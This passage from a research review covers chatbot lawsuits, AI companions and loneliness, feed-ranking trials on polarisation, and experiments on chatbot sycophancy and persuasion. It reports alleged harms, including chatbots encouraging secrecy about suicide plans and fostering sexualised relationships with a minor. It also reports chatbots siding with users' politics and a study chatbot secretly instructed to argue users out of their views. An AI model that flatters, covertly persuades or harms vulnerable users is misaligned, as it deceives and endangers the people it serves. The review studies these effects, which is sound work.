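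Lawsuits allege the most serious harms. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that the company had knowingly designed a dangerous product and that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense, sexualised relationship. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed suicide methods with him. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions.

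Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide what caused the death. In its response to the Raines, OpenAI said Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, had broken the company's terms of use, and had been urged by ChatGPT to seek help more than 100 times. On delusions, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

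Chat logs can be strong evidence that a product failed. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his parents, the developer needs to fix that whether or not it changed the outcome. The logs are much weaker evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths. Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would leave chat logs. Lawyers look for the worst of these logs, while people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. To estimate how many deaths chatbots cause, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use them, and to count the deaths prevented as well.

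### The case for companionship

De Freitas argues in an article carried by To Vima that the best companion apps "really do work—and work well". Talking to one does relieve loneliness during the conversation, and by more than people expect. On a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection, people about to talk to an AI companion expected to score 43.6 afterwards, but they scored 34.5. Many lonely people may therefore never try something that would comfort them. Companions are also cheap and available at three in the morning, when the alternative is often to lie awake alone. In the 15-minute experiment, people who did nothing became lonelier.

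Some longer-term evidence is also favourable. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial in which one group of students used Replika according to a detailed plan, while another had access to counselling and mental health events. The plan included regularly sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments, so the result may not apply to people who use Replika without such a plan. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports a broader claim by Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, that companions make people happier and that this happiness spreads through the rest of their lives. The trial by Guingrich and Graziano found no sign of this after three weeks with Replika.

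The best argument for companion chatbots is that the unfavourable trials tested the wrong people. Most students can find someone to text, and many of the French adults presumably had friends they could have invited to dinner. A housebound widow may have neither option, so even relief that fades by morning could be worth having.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning isolated people to a chatbot companion, their usual routine, or regular phone calls from a trained volunteer. The calls are a fair comparison, since De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which four weeks of empathetic calls, each about ten minutes long, reduced loneliness. The trial would need to measure loneliness on ordinary mornings as well as right after a conversation, record whether participants saw less of the few people in their lives, and continue for some time after the companion was withdrawn. It would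 need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

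## Do recommender systems polarise the people who use them?

Ranking posts by predicted engagement shows people more political hostility, at least on X and in an experiment on Bluesky. Its effect on how they feel about their political opponents seems small. When researchers moved hostile posts lower in people's feeds, feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Several large trials that changed feeds in other ways detected no difference.

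### Do hostile posts rank higher?

The usual explanation for polarisation starts with what people share. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own. If a platform scores posts by predicted shares and replies, attacks on opponents will tend to rank higher, and people who read them every day may come to dislike the other side more. But a platform could amplify hostile posts without changing anyone's feelings, so amplification and polarisation need separate evidence.

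Figures on sharing don't prove that hostility itself attracts engagement, since politicians who attack their opponents may have keener followers. Experiments that change how much toxic content people see are more convincing. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a field experiment as causal evidence that toxic posts get more engagement.

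Auditors test whether ranking favours such posts by comparing a user's ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts that person follows. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 American Twitter users and asked the users about every tweet. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more animosity towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47). Users said they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, although Twitter had found in its own tests that ranking made people spend longer on the site.

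Political tweets from the ranked feed also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. But Milli and colleagues asked about this right after each tweet, and the feeling may fade within hours.

In a newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model played one of 14 American personas on each account and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it set social or political groups against each other in a moral conflict. In the table, the shares for the ranked feed are calculated from the other two columns.

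| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |

The 39% rise in toxic posts amounts to about 1.5 extra toxic posts in every hundred. It came entirely from the left-leaning personas, whose ranked feeds contained 80% more toxic posts than their chronological ones.

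Artificial users are very useful because researchers know each one's politics before X has had any chance to influence them. However, a three-week-old account has little in common with one whose owner has spent ten years choosing whom to follow. X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison covers both the order of posts and the wider range of posts X can choose from.

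Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could control the ranking completely. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on an eight-week trial with 2,000 users around the 2024 election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently. Seeing others as more hostile is different from becoming more hostile, so the trial is stronger evidence that engagement ranking distorts people's picture of public opinion than that it polarises them.

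### Meta's 2020 election trials

The first large trials of whether feeds change people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the new feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues or political knowledge.

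When Facebook users were shown a chronological feed, uncivil posts fell by 43%, from an average of 3.2% of the feed, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Political content also increased. Facebook's usual ranking had therefore shown people more incivility but less politics than a chronological feed would have, so we can't assume that every platform's ranking works like X's. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media.

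Another trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the theory that people become polarised in echo chambers, where they mostly hear from their own side. The researchers first measured how common echo chambers were among all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Most of this material was not about politics, and political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

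The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers, comparing normal feeds with feeds that ranked like-minded sources lower. Over three months, these sources supplied 53.7% of the normal feeds and 36.2% of the altered ones. Most of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear leaning, and few came from the other side. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

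In a third trial, researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Participants saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but were no more or less polarised, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains.

Meta's involvement has made some people suspicious of these results. Meta employees were on the research team, and the company's own classifiers decided which sources counted as like-minded. But the academics registered their analysis plans before they had the data and had the final say over what they published, and Meta could not block publication. A more serious limitation is that nearly everyone in the trials had already used ranked feeds for years.

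### Turning X's algorithm on and off

If a feed has already changed what people think, taking it away may not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, when 76% of the participants were on the ranked feed and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched feeds, in one direction or the other, and the rest kept the feed they already had. The final sample was 4,965 people.

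Turning it on moved some opinions to the right. The table covers the people who started on the chronological feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Turned algorithm on |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of chosen policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

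Across all the questions on policy and current events, people who turned the algorithm on ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who didn't. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect, since the comparison for turning the algorithm off included 3,759 people, while the one for turning it on included only 1,206. Neither change affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

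Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. X's ranked feed includes posts from strangers, and it contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). Some users who see a conservative activist's posts then follow that person. Turning the algorithm off removes much less of its influence than one might expect, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone these users follow, including the activists they found through the ranked feed.

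The lists of accounts people followed are consistent with this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who turned the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the difference is about ten people. The researchers also examined what these users' chronological feeds would have contained. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on.

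However, nobody in the trial turned the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer that its influence lasts by comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial with people who hadn't, and these groups may differ in ways that no survey detected. People who change a default setting might also react differently to what they read. The account-following explanation is plausible and has some direct support, but confirming it would require a trial in which the same people go through both changes.

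The shift to the right in Gauthier and colleagues' trial seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That would widen the gap between the parties on policy, which a move to the right does not necessarily do, although people felt no colder towards their opponents. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups responded differently.

The direction of the shift may also be specific to one platform at one time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. In another country, the same kind of ranking might favour the left.

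### Taking hostile posts out of the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostility directly. They didn't need X's cooperation because their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, sent the posts to a server for scoring, and displayed the feed in a new order about three seconds later.

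The scoring had two stages. A language model first picked out political posts, then checked each of them for eight things:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side socially
- biased treatment of politically charged facts

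A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight features. A post would probably score four if it said that the other party's voters are traitors, that no decent person would have one to dinner, that any senator who works with them should resign, and that their votes shouldn't count. A post that only called the other party's budget a disgrace would score one at most. By this strict standard, about a third of the political posts that participants saw were hostile. Those hostile posts made up 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

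The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. After three days with their normal feeds, they spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first (727 people), the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second (529 people), it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

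| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | +0.15 to +4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Somebody who would otherwise have rated the other party at 25 would therefore rate it at about 27 after a week with fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues point out that this difference is equivalent to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison is useful, but it makes the effect look more impressive than it should, because the national trend is a lasting change, whereas the researchers measured theirs the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long it lasted. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from the equivalent of a few months of the trend to nearly six years.

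Still, the experiments are good evidence of a causal effect. Increasing and reducing exposure to hostile posts moved participants' feelings in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, although this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

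Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had no larger an effect than adding a few. This may be because attacks from a reader's own side are especially powerful, or the similarity may be chance, given how uncertain both estimates are.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that hostile posts rank highly because they get more engagement. They may instead rank highly because ranking favours political posts in general. That can't be the full explanation, because Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranking raised the share of polarising posts by more than the share of political posts. The kinds of posts that get shared may also differ from those that get likes or replies.

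### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* applied the browser-extension method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and lengthened the test from a week to six months. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. Two alternatives ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third favoured posts that defied political stereotypes, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

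The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by an average of 1.5 points across all five versions. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The clearest reductions in polarisation came from adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and from ranking constructive posts higher and hostile ones lower (0.042), though the trial was too small to show that these worked better than the other versions.

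The result calls for caution because affective polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and the effect on it was only just statistically significant. The trial found no effect on empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also reports no effect in short surveys inside the feed, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found their largest effect in surveys of that kind. But the estimated effects of all five versions were in the same direction, which would be somewhat unlikely if none of them worked.

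The researchers expect that a platform could achieve more, partly because the extension only worked on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. The commercial cost might be small, since people spent only 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, and spent 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the posts that defied stereotypes and the added news, even though reading the news can evidently make people a little less hostile.

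### Why the trials disagree

| What the researchers changed | Platform | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order instead of ranking | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| A third less from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Ranking turned on or off | X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Hostile posts lowered or added | X | 1 week | About 2 degrees either way |
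| Constructive posts or news promoted | Facebook, Reddit, X | 6 months | Gap narrowed by 1.5 points |

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that Piccardi and colleagues' results appear to contradict Meta's. Quattrociocchi thinks they help to reconcile the evidence, because changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing which side they hear from does little. Quattrociocchi's reading is more convincing. Like-minded sources on Facebook may post about things other than politics, such as recipes, and hiding those posts shouldn't change how people feel about the opposing party.

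The studies also reduced exposure to hostility by very different amounts. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts by about 1.4 in every hundred, while Piccardi and colleagues pushed down nearly 10 in every hundred, in feeds that were about a third political. The studies defined hostility differently, but the gap between these figures is large enough to matter.

This may also explain why turning on X's own algorithm didn't make people colder towards their opponents. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, the algorithm accounted for about a quarter of the polarising posts in the ranked feed (4.5 of 18.5 percentage points). If removing 91% of hostile posts warms feelings by 2.11 degrees, and the effect is proportional, removing a quarter would warm them by a little over half a degree. This estimate is rough because the studies defined hostility differently and took place at different times,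 but it suggests the algorithm could have an effect too small for Gauthier and colleagues to detect.

Meta's trials could also have missed small effects. Nyhan and colleagues reported a limit of 0.12 standard deviations, which is 2.4 degrees if ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. An effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found would fall within that limit. The trials ruled out only larger effects, although headlines reported "no effect on polarisation".

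Earlier exposure to ranked feeds could explain why opinions didn't change when people turned X's algorithm off, but it doesn't explain why turning the algorithm on didn't change affective polarisation either. It also didn't prevent change in Piccardi and colleagues' study, where participants came to feel warmer towards the other party despite having used X's ranked feed before.

The choice of outcome also matters. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed changed opinions about the news but not feelings about the parties, so a company that measured only affective polarisation would have missed the feed's main political effect. They suggest that this is because feelings about the parties are more settled. Someone who has voted Democrat for thirty years is unlikely to change how they feel about both parties in seven weeks, but they may have no firm view about a new criminal investigation,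 so a few dozen posts could shape their opinion of it.

### Do video recommendations lead people to extremes?

Critics accuse video sites of leading viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones through recommendations. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2020 audit that traced such routes through the channels YouTube recommended. These routes show only that viewers could reach extreme videos by following recommendations. Milli and colleagues note that, in later studies, people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites.

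In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran experiments that gave viewers recommendations like those of a filter bubble, in which software keeps offering what suits a person's existing views. Short-term exposure had only limited effects on polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* counts these experiments among studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. Brief exposure is also a poor test of the effects of watching such recommendations regularly for years.

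Even if people find extreme channels mainly through subscriptions, the recommender may have influenced what they subscribed to. On X, the ranked feed seems to have influenced whom people chose to follow. YouTube's recommendations could likewise have led someone to a channel months before they subscribed to it. To settle this, researchers would need to know how viewers first came across the channels they now seek out.

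### Are media, parties and users' own choices more to blame?

The best argument against blaming ranking is that polarisation was rising long before ranked feeds were common. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* puts the rise in American affective polarisation at about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, or 24 points in all. About half of that period had passed before Facebook existed, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. Cable television, talk radio and the parties must have caused much of this increase. The 1.5-point reduction from altered feeds is about a sixteenth of the total rise.

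Users also seek out material that favours their own side. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, those people engaged with a larger share of the ones that remained. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, and it contained less hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. A platform that ranked posts by what users said they wanted might therefore make their feeds less hostile but more one-sided.

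Some of the harmful content comes from politicians. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X feeds. Those people became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less material from unreliable sources. This suggests that who posts matters as well as how a platform ranks the posts, although the experiment was about the accuracy of people's beliefs, not their feelings towards opponents.

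The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, which features an interview with Andrew Guess, uses the Meta trials to suggest that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. That is a fair reading of the trials, but ranking is hard to separate completely from the other causes. For example, a user's choice to follow an activist may begin with a recommendation, and politicians who learn that attacks spread further have a reason to write more of them.

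Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether capture more than the effect of its ranking, because participants also stop seeing the activists, the politicians and the arguments in the comments. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Changing the order of Facebook's feed in 2020 had no detectable effect, so much of the platform's influence may come from what people post and whom they follow. If so, a better ranking formula would only partly reduce that influence.

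## Do conversations with chatbots push political opinions apart or together?

Short conversations with ordinary chatbots don't seem to push supporters of rival parties further apart. Chatbots told to agree with the user can make political views slightly more extreme, and people like them better than chatbots that argue back. The bigger risk may therefore come from people choosing chatbots that share their politics, but few experiments have tested this.

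### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A chatbot could move everyone's opinions in the same direction, move each user further the way they already lean, or change how users feel about their opponents. The first isn't polarisation. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a carbon tax from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and everyone then talks to one of two invented chatbots.

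| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After a chatbot that favours the tax | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| After a chatbot that agrees with each user | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The first chatbot raises support by one point, which could decide a referendum, but leaves Democrats and Republicans as far apart as before. The second widens the gap between them by half without changing the overall average. Neither result shows whether the two groups came to dislike each other more.

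PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which Jillian Fisher and colleagues had people discuss politics with biased models. After a few exchanges, people tended to move towards the model's side, whichever party they supported. A company that did this to millions of users would have a worrying amount of power, but it might not polarise them.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

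Whether the second effect is likely depends partly on how much chatbots adapt to a user's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested this with 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems. The scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with users whatever their politics. xAI's Grok sided with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude almost never took a position except with strongly conservative users, with whom it did so 35% of the time, usually without siding with them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user much the same answer. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, which shows that they are able to agree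 with users and that their restraint on politics comes from how developers built them.

These tendencies can change without notice. Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped siding with liberals on abortion but still sided with conservatives. Researchers may therefore learn little about a new version from an experiment on the previous one.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found more widespread agreement with users. A language model played users who never stated their ideology but let it show as they discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. The news sources they recommended and the confidence they expressed in the same facts also varied by user. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' politics more when they could infer those politics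 correctly from the context. So a chatbot that remembers a year of conversations might agree with its user more than a chatbot in an experiment that has no history with the participant.

### Does agreement make views more extreme?

The most direct test comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

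Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme. An ordinary chatbot, the type most like what people use, had no significant effect on extremity.

A later experiment separated the effects of flattery and facts by comparing chatbots that gave one-sided facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but had little effect on people's opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a similar result from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which slanted information had a strong effect on people's attitudes and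 a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. Developers would therefore do more to limit these effects by correcting selective evidence than by removing compliments.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which had instructions to strengthen their views, weaken them or avoid politics. The conversations could reduce people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. This conflicts with the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. The topics and instructions differed, and an effect that depends on such details is probably not large.

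In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 Americans to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and talking to one reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

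The convergence probably occurred because even a biased chatbot can raise points people hadn't considered. If 62% of its points support a user's view, the other 38% don't, and someone deciding alone might not have thought of any of them. Users may also discount some of the agreement because they expect it. The researchers then made the chatbot more sycophantic, which raised the share of supporting points to 77%, and the convergence almost vanished. People were still no further apart than those who had decided alone.

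Most of these decisions, such as forecasting the stock market, had nothing to do with parties, so the result may not extend to partisan arguments, where friendships can depend on people's views. The warning from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also comes from a non-political task, in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and people's confidence rose by 5.4 points. The chatbot offered examples that fitted the guess instead of examples that might have shown it was wrong.

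In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), Egorov and Sonin use a mathematical model to explain when biased advice would polarise people. Users who expect a chatbot to tilt its advice towards what they want to hear can correct for the tilt, although they still learn less than they would from a frank adviser. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for evidence, and their factual beliefs drift towards their politics. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that many people underestimate the tilt when discussing politics.

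### Chatbots compared with citizens' discussions

It is hard to say which changes of opinion are bad. Someone who changes their mind about nuclear power after learning how much waste it produces has not obviously been harmed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) deals with this by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again.

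Hewitt and colleagues treat these polls as a standard because people can accept the process without agreeing on what conclusion it should reach. Participants hear from opponents and learn about the subject, and any who change their minds do so for reasons they recognise. This standard is more useful than counting every change of opinion as manipulation, or counting none. It is still imperfect, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and a chatbot might occasionally give better information than the poll did.

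The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about either some of these proposals or travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

On average, opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the policies seems to have caused it. The six models had similar effects.

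The results for polarisation were less encouraging. All figures in the table are on a 0–10 scale.

| Change in | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Spread of everyone's opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | About +0.1 |

The polls brought the parties closer together, while the chatbots did not change the gap between them, like the first chatbot in the carbon tax example, which moved only the average. The wider spread of opinions could be a sign of polarisation, but it could also come from disagreement within each party. The policy conversations may not have caused it, because the change did not differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07).

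Hewitt and colleagues planned the analysis of the spread in advance, but not the analysis of the party gap. Researchers can measure a gap in many ways, and if they choose one after seeing the data, they may unintentionally pick the one that gives the most striking result. The party comparison is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a good reason to run another study. Also, more than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, which is not the main issue that divides Americans.

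The researchers suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots didn't narrow the gap, but they didn't test this. The polls also differed from the conversations in other ways. A poll can take a whole weekend, and participants meet people from the other party, whom they may find more reasonable than they expected. A chatbot can describe the other side's best arguments, but the user doesn't meet the people who hold those views.

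### When the chatbot belongs to a party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their view. Each participant then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot posing as a Republican who also opposed them.

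People expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree. Kim and colleagues predicted that conversations that went against these expectations would reduce polarisation most. The table compares three of the groups with people whose chatbot supported their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between the parties (points out of 100) | Satisfaction with the conversation (1–5) |
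|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 |

The unexpected ally from the other party had the largest effect. Before the conversations, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the ally narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, or about a ninth. Most of the change came from warmth towards the other party, which rose by 4.3 points, about twice the effect of a week with fewer hostile posts on X. People in this group also thought the two parties were closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points out of 100.

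When a chatbot from someone's own party disagreed with them, affective polarisation fell mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. This is a less attractive way to reduce it, since nobody has to think better of their opponents. The effect of disagreement from an opposing party's chatbot is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

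None of the conversations had a clear effect on how extreme people's own positions were. When 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, almost all the differences between the groups had gone, but people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own view.

The experiment also had no group that talked about something other than politics, so it cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot from the user's own party increased polarisation, the other chatbots reduced it, or both. People enjoyed that agreeable chatbot most, although it did the least to bring the parties together.

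Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can help by disagreeing. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 people and found that chatbots moderated people's most polarised views by arguing against them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking for five minutes with a chatbot that represented a typical opponent reduced animosity. Its main measure of animosity was whether people would choose a conversation with the other side over three minutes of reflecting on death. That choice implies that getting people to start such conversations may be harder than making the conversations effective.

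### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers asked people to talk about a set subject for a few minutes. Many people fear that a familiar chatbot could gradually change its users' opinions without their noticing, by slipping political points into everyday conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

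Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned some to a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the next eight weeks, it did so whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

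| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
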